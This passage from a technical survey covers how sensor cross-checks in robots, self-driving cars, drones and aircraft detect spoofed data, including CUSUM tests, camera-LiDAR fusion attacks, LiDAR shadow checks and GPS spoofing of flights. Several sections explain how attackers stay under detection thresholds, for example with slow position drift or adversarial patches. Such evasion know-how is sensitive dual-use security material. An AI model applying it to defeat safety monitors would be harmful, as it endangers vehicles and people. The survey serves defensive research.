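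An attacker can evade this rule by keeping a manipulation just under the threshold, so that the count never starts, or by exceeding the threshold too briefly to complete the count. The rule therefore doesn't limit how large a brief manipulation can be. Cline and colleagues reduce this second problem by labeling a robot "suspect" after a short run of alarms and "faulty" only after a longer one. The robot regains its healthy status only after a run of normal readings.

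Some systems respond to a long disagreement by accepting the sensor's reading. If PX4 is using a range finder as its active height source and the data stays inconsistent for five seconds, the filter resets its height to match the range finder. When other height sources are active, it declares the range finder faulty instead. The reset makes sense if the estimate has gone wrong by accident, but under a sustained attack it makes the filter accept the false value.

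### Adding up small disagreements

A test that remembers earlier residuals leaves less room below the threshold. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total *S*. After each comparison it adds the new *z*, subtracts a fixed bias *b*, and resets the total to zero if it is negative:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*).

The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero. Because *z* averages 1 for a single honest quantity, *b* must be greater than 1, or ordinary noise will eventually set off the alarm. Suppose *b* is 2, the alarm threshold is 20, and an attacker holds the camera and radar readings 4.1 metres apart, which is two standard deviations of their difference. Each *z* is then 4, too low to trigger either single-comparison test. But *S* grows by 2 with each comparison and passes 20 on the eleventh, after 1.1 seconds.

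Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, study a simpler alternative that adds up *z* over a fixed number of recent readings. To compare detectors, they ask how far an attacker can push a system without ever raising an alarm, assuming an attacker who knows the detector and can read and replace the sensor's measurements. Applied to the camera and radar, the same question gives these limits:

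| Test | Setting | Largest steady disagreement that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | 1% false alarm rate | 5.3 m |
| Single comparison | 0.1% false alarm rate | 6.8 m |
| Three alarms in a row | 1% threshold for each | 5.3 m |
| Sum of the last ten comparisons | 0.1% false alarm rate | 3.5 m |
| Cumulative sum | *b* = 2 | 2.9 m |

A smaller bias would tighten the last limit further, but the designer would then have to raise the alarm threshold to keep the same false alarm rate, which slows detection. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) adds that cumulative sums are designed for manipulations that persist once they begin. Intermittent manipulation takes longer to detect, especially if the operator has chosen a high threshold to avoid false alarms. None of these tests can detect changes that leave the residual unchanged.

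Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared single-comparison and cumulative tests on real equipment. Their detector checked the reported water level in a tank against the level predicted from the flow in and out, while an attacker with full knowledge of the detector falsified the level sensor. With single-comparison tests, undetected attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A cumulative test prevented the overflow at a setting that averaged one false alarm every 170 minutes. That average is approximate because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms. The cumulative test's advantage is better supported because it held across a range of thresholds.

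Better predictions also slowed the attacker. In another part of the plant, the attacker could push the water's acidity past a damaging level undetected in less than three minutes when the detector used a simple model of the process, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed model.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them based on manipulated inputs. Its cross-check detects 90% of manipulations and has a false alarm rate of 2%. It catches 9 of the 10 manipulated inputs but also flags about 200 of the 9,990 genuine ones, so only 9 of about 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

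Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the check caught all 10 manipulations, that share would rise only to about 5%. At the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. If detection is perfect and the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, then 66% of alarms are real. Cutting detection to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but keeping detection perfect and raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%.

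Axelsson expected people to ignore such a system, although he relied on studies of industrial plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The volume of alarms can also be unmanageable. Erbacher (2022) calculated in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that one organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift if it checked every incoming network packet and 0.37% of packets caused false alarms.

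Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the share of unmanipulated inputs flagged, others the share of alarms that are false, and a few the share of attacks missed. For the agent above, those figures are 2%, 96% and 10%. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the expected time between false alarms, so that an operator can see directly how often to expect an interruption.

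A second check can increase the share of alarms that are real. If the agent passes its 209 alarms to another check with the same error rates, and the two checks make mistakes independently, about 8 real alarms and 4 false ones remain. Two-thirds of the alarms are then real, but the two checks together miss 19% of manipulations, compared with 10% for one check.

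## Camera, LiDAR and radar checks in vehicles

A car's software has to merge camera, LiDAR and radar data into one list of nearby objects. When it merges them determines whether a cross-check still has separate sensor outputs to compare.

### Early and late fusion

*Early fusion* merges the sensors' data before the software detects any objects. In the version Khan and colleagues describe, the software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image, converts both into *features* (numbers that summarise the data), and joins the two sets. A single object detector then works from the joined set. Some researchers reserve "early fusion" for merging raw data and call the merging of features "mid-level" or "feature-level" fusion.

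In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own object detector, and the software then matches the detections, for example by how much their bounding boxes overlap.

Suppose the LiDAR detects a stalled truck and the camera software misses it. Late fusion then has an unmatched box, and the designer needs a rule for keeping or discarding such boxes. Keeping them all lets an attacker who controls one channel add an object that isn't there, while discarding them lets the same attacker erase a real one. Early fusion never produces an unmatched box because a single detector processes the data from both sensors. That detector either reports the truck or doesn't, and its output contains no record of the conflict.

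Some systems fall in between. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests one that uses each camera detection to select a cone-shaped region of LiDAR points, then looks for one object there. If the camera software misses a truck, the system never searches for it, however clearly the truck shows up in the LiDAR data.

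### Why a fused detector doesn't check its inputs

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses algebra to show how a falsified channel affects the output of early fusion. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features. If an attacker changes one camera feature by Δ, fused feature *i* changes by *w*ᵢΔ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight that connects them. The false camera feature therefore affects every fused feature that gives it any weight, even though the LiDAR data is still correct.

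The sum can also hide the conflict. Let *a* and *b* be numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly the camera and the LiDAR indicate a pedestrian, and let the fused feature be 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. The result is 0.3 if the camera gives 0 and the LiDAR gives 1, but it is also 0.3 if both give 0.3, so this value alone cannot distinguish a contradiction from weak agreement. A real network computes many such sums with different weights, so a later layer could in principle recover the difference, but training on recordings where the channels agree does little to develop this ability.

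Fusing camera and LiDAR data stops crude attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues added false LiDAR points to KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, without trying to match the camera images. Without any added defence, three of the four fused detectors they tested this way generally accepted fewer than 5% of the resulting fake vehicles. The fourth remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

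The attack was far stronger when the false LiDAR points matched the camera image. When the points lay in line with a real car, all eight object detectors in the study were vulnerable, including five that fused camera and LiDAR data. The attacker didn't need to tamper with the camera, because a single camera can't measure distance directly and its image was consistent with a vehicle anywhere along that line.

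Cheng and colleagues defeated detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data by manipulating only the camera input. They tested five such detectors on real driving data, assuming an attacker who knew the detector completely and could place a printed patch in the scene. A patch on a target object cut the detector's average confidence in that object from 0.727 to 0.151. For two of the five detectors, a patch elsewhere in the scene also hid nearby objects, and mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The attacks worked even though the LiDAR data was accurate throughout, which is surprising because LiDAR usually contributes more to locating objects in three dimensions, and LiDAR-only detectors are much more accurate than camera-only ones.

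*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) was more favourable to fusion, finding that it reduced the effect of camera-only attacks, although LiDAR remained a high-risk channel. The two results are compatible because the attackers differ. In *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, the attacker has malware in one sensor's software but no access to the driving algorithms or knowledge of the surroundings. Fusion may well defeat that attacker's camera manipulations but still fail against a patch designed for one particular detector.

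### How a model comes to rely on one channel

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If one channel already predicts the right answer in nearly every training example, using the other channel reduces the error very little, so the network may barely learn to use it. This barely reduces accuracy on unmanipulated data. It matters only when the first channel's data is false and the second channel provides the only evidence against it.

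In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested whether combining two views of the same LiDAR data helps detectors reject fake vehicles. Software can arrange the points as seen from above or as seen from the sensor. The sensor's view preserves which objects block which, and this can expose a fake vehicle. The researchers rebuilt two published designs that combine the views. Accuracy on moderately difficult cars rose slightly, but fake vehicles fooled the combined detectors as often as they fooled the original, which didn't use the sensor's view. The researchers found that the combined detectors relied mostly on the other representation.

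They then changed the order of the steps. A separate network first used the sensor's own view to score how likely each point was to belong to a vehicle, and the detector received those scores with the points. At the largest number of false points tested, the attack's success rate fell from more than 95% to less than 4.5%. The earlier designs also had access to the points that exposed the fakes. The change slightly reduced accuracy. On moderately difficult cars, average precision fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for one detector and from 78.6% to 76.6% for another.

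This experiment shows that adding useful evidence to a network's input doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. The experiment used two views of one channel, so it can't show how often the same thing happens between a camera and a LiDAR.

### Checks that compare sensors

An explicit cross-check keeps the channels separate long enough to compare them. Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, built one for a car with a LiDAR and stereo cameras, which estimate depth from the difference between two images. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, it makes three comparisons:

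- It matches the objects detected in the camera image with those detected in the LiDAR data.
- It picks distinctive points in the camera images and checks whether the LiDAR measured a corresponding point.
- It uses a learned model to predict sensor data and compares the prediction with the data the sensors captured.

Object matching can catch a whole vehicle that appears in only one channel. The point comparison uses less processed data, so it doesn't depend on both object detectors being right. The check suits crude attacks, which create this kind of mismatch between channels. Liu and Park acknowledged that it often fails when false LiDAR points lie behind or very near a real object. The object boxes can still match, and the point comparison may miss the false points because it examines only a small set of locations.

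With only two channels, a mismatch doesn't show which one is false. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) addresses this by using one LiDAR and three cameras. It converts their data into *disparity*, the shift in an object's position between two viewpoints, and calculates three errors, each involving a different set of three sensors. In KITTI recordings without an attack, all three errors stayed within set limits.

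The pattern of errors can then identify the attacked sensor. A falsified LiDAR should disturb the two comparisons that include it but not the one among the three cameras. A falsified camera should produce a different pattern. This works only if at most one sensor is under attack, which the method assumes. If two cameras were falsified, all three comparisons could fail, just as they would if only the third camera were faulty.

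The second channel can also be on another vehicle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's LiDAR scan with scans from its neighbours. Both channels are LiDAR, but their viewpoints differ, and false points aimed at one car don't automatically appear in another's data. The check requires a neighbour with a view of the same place, and that neighbour's data must be accurate when it arrives.

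### Checks that test one sensor against physics

Other checks need no second sensor. They ask whether one sensor's data could have come from a real object.

Sun and colleagues developed such a check, called CARLO, after studying a weakness in LiDAR object detectors. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 LiDAR points in the KITTI dataset. The attacker they considered could add no more than 200, but attacks with more than 60 false points succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors tested. The detectors had learned to detect distant and partly hidden cars from few points, so they also reported a car when equally few points appeared close ahead with nothing blocking the view.

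CARLO looks for laser pulses that should have hit the supposed car but went through it. It has two ways of doing this:

- The slower test divides the detected box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates what share of them the pulses crossed without hitting anything. That share is low for a real car because its surface blocks the pulses, and high for a fake one. The two groups didn't overlap in the researchers' data, but the test took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle.
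- The faster test counts the points behind the box and divides by all the points in that direction. It takes about 5 milliseconds, but stray points from the road make some real and fake vehicles look alike.

CARLO runs the faster test first to accept or reject the clear cases, then sends only the doubtful ones to the slower test. This brings the average time down to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. On KITTI scenes with fake vehicles 5 to 8 metres ahead, it caught about 95% of them. The attack's success rate fell from more than 95% to an average of about 5.5%. An attacker who knew about CARLO and tried to shrink the fake car's bounding box did no better.

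At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms were correct, but the researchers had added fake vehicles to the test scenes. That share would probably be much lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are rare.

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) checks objects by their LiDAR shadows and is meant to work also for pedestrians and cyclists, whose small size makes them hard for CARLO to judge. A solid object blocks the laser, so there should be almost no LiDAR points behind it. The researchers found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes. They attributed the ten exceptions to the objects' positions, such as a person standing in front of a vehicle.

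Shadow-Catcher first works out where the shadow should be. It draws lines from the LiDAR past the edges of the object's box and calculates the shadow's length as

*l* = *dh*/(*H* − *h*),

where *d* is the distance to the far side of the object, *h* is its height and *H* is the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the far side of a 1.5-metre-tall car is 8 metres away, the shadow is 24 metres long.

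It then scores any points inside the shadow. Points near the shadow's centre line or just behind the object count more than points at its edges, which may be there only because the estimated outline is slightly wrong. In tests, the method worked best when it used only points within 20 centimetres of the ground, which excludes branches and signs. If the score is too high, a final step examines how the points cluster, to try to tell a fake object from a real one whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

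In 600 scenes with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, Shadow-Catcher found 94% of the fakes, with a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object. The 120 scenes above contained about five objects each, so at this rate the scoring step would wrongly flag an object in roughly one scan in three. The final step could correct some of these errors.

Hau and colleagues got those results by giving Shadow-Catcher the correct box for every object, whereas a car has to use the boxes its detector produces. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher with boxes from real object detectors and got much worse results. In their tests with LiDAR points placed in line with real cars, it rejected 68% of real objects with one common LiDAR detector and 97% with one fused detector. If a box is slightly too small or in the wrong place, the expected shadow is in the wrong place too, and the check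 finds points where there should be none.

Both checks are less reliable at a distance because LiDAR points spread out, so a distant real car looks sparse and a sparse fake looks more convincing. Hau and colleagues put the reliable range of Shadow-Catcher at 10 metres with their LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues found that at 30 metres CARLO made almost no difference to the attack's success. They also found that an attacker could make CARLO dismiss a real car by adding false points behind it, so that the laser seemed to have passed through. This worked in more than 40% of attempts on cars 50 metres away.

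The tests with fakes at 5 to 8 metres may have measured these checks at distances where they matter less. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that a false object farther away is a more practical threat, because close-range spoofing is difficult with current LiDAR. If the object appears to move steadily towards the car, the motion-prediction software can forecast a collision and make the car brake hard before the object comes within Shadow-Catcher's range.

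Shadows can also reveal an object that an attacker has hidden from the object detector, because the object still blocks the laser. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search for empty regions with no detected object in front of them. Their method can then estimate the distance to the hidden obstacle.

### Checks across time

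Object detectors normally assign a label such as "car" or "person" without using the object's movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks whether the label fits the object's track. If something labeled a person has the size and movement of a car, the label is probably wrong. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker caused the mistake, so it isn't limited to one kind of perturbation.

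Checking an object's label against its movement requires movement that distinguishes one label from another. A parked car provides less evidence, and the check can't expose a fake car that moves like a real one, because its label matches its movement. Tracking objects over time can also fail to expose false detections. Hallyburton and colleagues gave their tracker a chi-square test with a 99% threshold, but it accepted eight of ten false detections in a two-second attack because the false vehicle moved smoothly enough to match the tracker's prediction.

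The checks differ in how many channels they use, which largely determines what they miss:

| Check | What it compares | Channels | Known or likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Park | Camera and LiDAR objects and points | Two | False points near real objects |
| *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* | Depth from a LiDAR and three cameras | Four | More than one false sensor |
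| Zhang, Li and colleagues | LiDAR scans from neighbouring cars | Two or more | No neighbour with a view, or false data from one |
| CARLO | LiDAR points and how solid objects block light | One | Distant fakes and small objects |
| Shadow-Catcher | LiDAR objects and the shadows they should cast | One | Distant fakes and inaccurate boxes |
| PercepGuard | An object's label and its movement | One | Fakes that move as their label suggests |

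Only the first three are cross-checks in the sense used here. The other three can run on a car with a single working sensor, and they can also provide the outside evidence needed to tell which channel is wrong when two sensors disagree.

### Camera and radar in 2026

Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns cameras and LiDAR. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They altered one sensor's data at a time in nuScenes, a set of driving recordings that includes radar. They applied eight kinds of blur or distortion to the camera images. For the radar, they added false points, removed real ones or changed the distances.

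| Manipulation | Change in object-detection accuracy | Change in depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vertical motion blur in the camera image | Down 14% to 20% | Up 37% to 251% |
| Strong vertical motion blur in the camera image | Down 25% | Up 116% to 412% |
| Removal of 70% of radar points | Down about 3% | Up 2% to 4% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | Down 4% to 8% | Up 13% to 21% |

The detectors seem to resist radar attacks well mainly because they make little use of the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors usually find candidate objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match one of them. They then discard false radar points with no matching object in the image, but also true radar points from a car that the camera software has missed. A detector that hardly changes when most of its radar data disappears can't get much help from the radar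 when its camera image is false.

The percentages don't measure exactly how much more vulnerable the camera is, because no common scale relates an amount of blur to a number of missing radar points. The researchers also applied general distortions rather than ones designed to fool a particular detector, so a determined attacker might do more damage through either sensor. All five detectors are research designs with public code, and commercial systems may combine their sensors differently. Still, even the mild blur did substantial harm, although the radar data was accurate in every camera test.

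Zhou and colleagues propose an explicit cross-check as one remedy. For each radar point, it would compare the radar's distance *d*ᵣ with the camera software's estimate *d*꜀:

*e* = |*d*꜀ − *d*ᵣ| / (*σ*꜀ + *σ*ᵣ + *ε*),

where *σ*꜀ and *σ*ᵣ describe the uncertainty of the two estimates and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example of a car at 40 metres according to the camera and 46 metres according to the radar, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5 metres, *e* is 2.4.

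This resembles the normalised residual, but it adds the standard deviations where the chi-square test adds the variances. A single threshold on *e* therefore gives different false alarm rates for different sensor pairs. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 2.4 gives a rate of about 0.36% for this camera and radar but only about 0.07% for two equally accurate sensors. To keep the rate the same, a designer would have to set a separate threshold for each pair or use the chi-square test.

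Zhou and colleagues also propose comparing the speed that radar measures with the motion in successive camera images. When the sensors disagree, a prediction from earlier frames could help show which one has changed. They present the whole proposal as future work and report no detection or false alarm rates.

Researchers have measured attacks on fused detectors much more thoroughly than the cross-checks meant to catch them. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025 and listed the absence of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a gap in the field. This slightly overstates the gap, since Liu and Park had published such a defence in 2021.

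## Satellite positioning against inertial and other motion sensors

Many vehicles get their position from satellite systems. GPS is the American one, and GNSS is the general term for GPS and its equivalents. Researchers have tested most attacks on cameras and LiDAR with recordings or simulations, but airline crews encounter false satellite signals on routine flights.

### Why a receiver accepts false signals

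Satellite signals are weaker than the background radio noise by the time they reach Earth, and most carry no proof of who sent them (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, *Navigating Turbulence*, 2025). The signal format is public, and most devices "blindly" trust what they receive, according to an FAA briefing. An aircraft at cruising altitude can be in line of sight of a transmitter 300 miles away, so a spoofer can affect it without aiming at it.

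Receivers have their own check, called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance from each satellite and uses these distances to work out four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the error in its clock. Four satellites are just enough for this, so they leave no spare measurement to check the answer against. With six, the receiver can identify a single faulty satellite and exclude it. For example, if one signal makes its satellite seem 300 metres too far away, the distances fit together well only in the group of five satellites that leaves it out.

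A spoofer can instead send six false signals that all fit a point 5 kilometres to the east. Every group of five then fits that point, so RAIM detects no fault. The FAA slides from 2016 call RAIM "only partially effective" against spoofing. RAIM may still give some protection in real attacks. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), describes a mixture of real and false signals around the aircraft, and such a mixture may not fit any single point.

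Some groups of drones compare their satellite positions with the distances they measure between one another. This exposes a single spoofed drone, but not an attack that shifts all their satellite positions by the same amount. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, one such detector flagged a common shift only 1.7% of the time, less than its 5% false alarm rate. A single transmitter can preserve the distances exactly for at most nine receivers, so the attack is harder on large swarms.

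### Predicting the position from motion

An inertial cross-check uses evidence that doesn't come from satellites. It has four steps:

1. The software starts from a position, velocity and orientation that it trusts.
2. The software updates the orientation from the gyroscope readings.
3. It converts the accelerometer readings from the vehicle's own axes to directions on the map, removes the effect of gravity, and adds up the result once to get velocity and again to get position.
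4. When a satellite fix arrives, the software subtracts the predicted position from it and tests the residual, allowing for errors in both.

The orientation matters because gravity is so strong. If the estimate of the vehicle's tilt is wrong by just 0.06 degrees, the software counts part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.01 metres per second squared. In the earlier example, an error of that size put the position 18 metres off after one minute.

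The check therefore has to tolerate a larger residual as time passes. Suppose it allows 5 metres for errors in the satellite fix plus 0.005*t*² metres for inertial drift after *t* seconds. The table compares this allowance with three attacks that move the satellite fix steadily away from the true position.

| Time since the last trusted fix | Allowance | False offset at 0.3 m/s | False offset at 0.5 m/s | False offset at 1 m/s |
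|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.5 m | 3 m | 5 m | 10 m, alarm |
| 30 seconds | 9.5 m | 9 m | 15 m, alarm | 30 m, alarm |
| 1 minute | 23 m | 18 m | 30 m, alarm | 60 m, alarm |
| 2 minutes | 77 m | 36 m | 60 m | 120 m, alarm |
| 5 minutes | 455 m | 90 m | 150 m | 300 m |

The slowest attack never sets off the alarm. The other two set it off only until the allowance overtakes them, after about 89 seconds for the 0.5 m/s attack and about 195 seconds for the 1 m/s attack. Aircraft have much better inertial sensors, so their allowance grows more slowly.

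Most systems limit the drift by using satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate, but this gives an attacker a different opening. Suppose a filter moves its estimate 20% of the way towards each new fix, once a second, and an attacker shifts the fixes by 0.5 m/s. The residual levels off at 2.5 metres, because 20% of that is the half metre by which the attacker shifts the fixes each second. After a minute the estimate is about 28 metres wrong, but the residual is still 2.5 metres. An uncorrected inertial estimate would have exposed this attack after about 11 seconds. A designer may therefore want to navigate by a corrected estimate and check it against an uncorrected one that is restarted from time to time. The risk in restarting is that the new starting point may already be false.

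*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* gives a formula for the slowest steady attack that a drifting reference can expose. If the reference can drift at up to *γ*, the attack starts at time *t*ₛ and the flight ends at time *T*, the attack's speed must exceed

2*γ* / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*).

The factor of 2 comes from counting the drift twice. The designer has to set the alarm threshold above the largest drift expected without an attack, *γT*. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack, which hides another *γT* of the attacker's shift. For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is 2.67*γ*. The limit measured in simulation was 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres per second, which the researchers attributed to sensor noise. If the reference drifts at 1 centimetre per second, an attacker could shift the position at just under 4 centimetres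 per second without detection, or about 24 metres in ten minutes. These tests used a landmark-based position as the reference. The error of an inertial reference would grow at an increasing rate.

### Tests of an inertial spoofing monitor

*Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that makes up for RAIM's weakness. It predicts the distance to each satellite from the inertial data and compares the predictions with the measurements, leaving out one satellite at a time. If an unreasonable residual remains whichever satellite is left out, a single faulty satellite can't explain it, and the monitor infers spoofing. From then on it uses only inertial data.

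The researchers simulated flights at 380 locations, following the test procedure in an industry standard, with three kinds of false path:

| False path | Result |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump in position | Met the 99% target for a jump of 0.3 nautical miles, about 560 metres |
| Sudden change in speed | Met the 99% target at about 50 metres per second |
| Acceleration away from the true path | 93% success with the worst timing, 99.6% with the best |

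These results fit the arithmetic above. A sudden jump in position contradicts the inertial data at once, while a gradual departure gives the drift allowance time to grow. The researchers chose a false speed of 50 metres per second because the 99% claim held there, but that speed is large enough to put the position 15 kilometres off in five minutes. They consider a sudden jump the most probable threat, which matches many reports from pilots, but their tests offer little reassurance about an attacker who shifts the position slowly.

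The simulated aircraft also flew straight and level during the attack, after losing its satellite signals for no more than ten seconds. The researchers doubt that such short outages are realistic. They report that the monitor can generally detect spoofing after longer outages, but that its ability to do so depends heavily on the inertial sensors.

### What has happened to aircraft

*Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by OpsGroup, an association of aircraft operators and crew, put the number of spoofed flights at about 300 a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. Felux and colleagues found that the number fell below 500 a day from about September, mainly because spoofing decreased in the Middle East and around the Black Sea.

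Murphy reports on 886 Boeing aircraft that recorded GPS problems automatically. They made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025 and had a GPS event on 90,532 of them. Most of these 90,532 flights lost the signal, and 19% had position errors, which is about one in 18 of all flights. Position errors include unusually uncertain positions as well as false ones, so the 19% isn't a count of spoofing. On 92% of the affected flights, the symptoms ended before landing.

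CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the association of air traffic service providers, describes the effect on controllers. In one region next to a conflict zone, they filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, 799 of them about spoofing. Controllers had to guide 513 aircraft by radar because the crews could not navigate on their own, and 50 aircraft left their cleared route or altitude. The true numbers are probably higher because reporting rules are unclear. In April 2024, an aircraft cleared to land in good weather received a ground-proximity warning and climbed to 6,500 feet without permission, although the published altitude for an abandoned landing was 2,000 feet.

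The sources disagree about how well aircraft detect spoofing. According to CANSO, current avionics do not detect it automatically and give no specific alert. Felux and colleagues write that most passenger aircraft have proved effective at detecting it and excluding GPS from their position estimate. Both can be partly right, since a navigation computer may reject an implausible fix without identifying the cause, while other systems on the same aircraft keep using it. NBAA, the US business aviation association, notes that many flight decks alert the crew when position sources disagree. Murphy, the most cautious, writes that engineers designed the onboard cross-checks for signal failures, that their effectiveness is "unquantified for spoofing", and that some systems barely check satellite data.

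The crew must therefore do much of the comparison themselves. The FAA's GNSS interference guide, version 1.1 of March 2026, lists time shifts, conflicting positions and false terrain warnings among the signs of interference, as AVweb reports. It tells pilots to compare satellite data with other sources and use an independent time reference. Time is a useful extra channel because spoofing often changes the aircraft's clock, sometimes by hours, and pilots can detect the change by checking an ordinary watch.

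RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces a warning that the effects of spoofing can start late and continue after the spoofing ends. Felux and colleagues studied 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea in summer 2024 and found that 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace.

### When false satellite data reaches the reference

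In several reported cases, the inertial system should have contradicted the false GPS position but became unreliable too. AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present a Growing Danger to Aviation* (2024) describes a Gulfstream G650 leaving Tel Aviv in October 2023. Within minutes, its GPS, inertial and flight management positions were all unreliable, and the navigation system placed the aircraft 225 nautical miles south of its true position. Controllers noticed that the aircraft was off course.

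In another case, the pilot of an Embraer Phenom near Lahore in 2022 reported that losing GPS also disabled the system that measures the aircraft's orientation and heading. The compass display spun, the autopilot disconnected, and a terrain warning sounded. The pilot wasn't sure whether the cause was jamming or spoofing. Aircraft can therefore depend on satellite data for more than position. IATA (2023), the airlines' association, warns that some business aircraft use this data as a reference for flight stability systems.

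Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIN that the inertial system in such cases accepts a GPS fix "without enough skepticism" and uses it to update its own position, velocity and internal settings. A business jet may carry two or three GPS receivers and two inertial systems, but one attack can affect them all. According to Honeywell Aerospace, older systems immediately follow a jump in GPS position, while newer combined systems hold their position at first but are eventually affected by the false data too. Klaus Blatter of Litef, another manufacturer, told AIN that a system may reject false data at first and accept it later, once it looks consistent again.

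An uncontaminated reference helps only if the aircraft uses it. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the airline pilots' federation, warns that some navigation systems give GPS precedence even when the inertial and radio positions are valid. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) describes newer flight management computers that choose whichever source reports the highest accuracy, so they may choose a spoofed GPS receiver, which can report high accuracy while giving a false position. The airline UPS warned its pilots that switching GPS off in the flight computer would not protect the terrain-warning system, which receives GPS data separately.

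In other cases, one channel really was separate and the comparison worked. In December 2023, the crew of a Bombardier Global 6500 near Lahore ran one flight management system with GPS and another without it. The two positions differed by 75 nautical miles, and air traffic control confirmed that the aircraft was on the right track. The workgroup also describes emergency beacons that transmitted spoofed positions in 2024. The rescue network could still find their true locations because it independently calculates a beacon's position from the timing and frequency of its signal.

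### Slow drift against drones

Drone autopilots already test each satellite fix against a prediction, but mainly to reject sudden glitches. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* simulated eight drones running the ArduPilot autopilot while false signals moved their positions by 20 centimetres per second. The drones drifted about 10 metres off course, and no built-in alarm sounded in any of the 20 runs. In a separate single-drone test, the alarm missed the gradual attack but sounded when the spoofing stopped abruptly, because the true position then looked like a glitch.

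A separate monitor, run on the recorded residuals after the flights, smoothed out the noise and detected every attack at speeds from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with 20 runs at each speed. This monitor is the detector described earlier, and its false alarm rate is uncertain.

Even a more sensitive monitor can miss some attacks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives an upper bound on the residual from the largest estimation error and the largest satellite disturbance, so an attack that keeps both small also keeps the residual small. Khazraei and colleagues proved in 2024 that a stealthy GPS attack can make a single vehicle deviate without limit over time.

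### Slow drift against self-driving cars

A car has much less room for error. On a local road, a deviation of 0.9 metres can take it off the road, and 2.4 metres can put it in the opposite lane, according to *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020). The researchers studied the localization software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system used in robotaxis. The software uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS, inertial data and a position found by matching LiDAR scans to a map, and rejects any measurement that fails a chi-square test. The researchers assumed an attacker who follows the car, tracks its position and controls what its GPS receiver reports.

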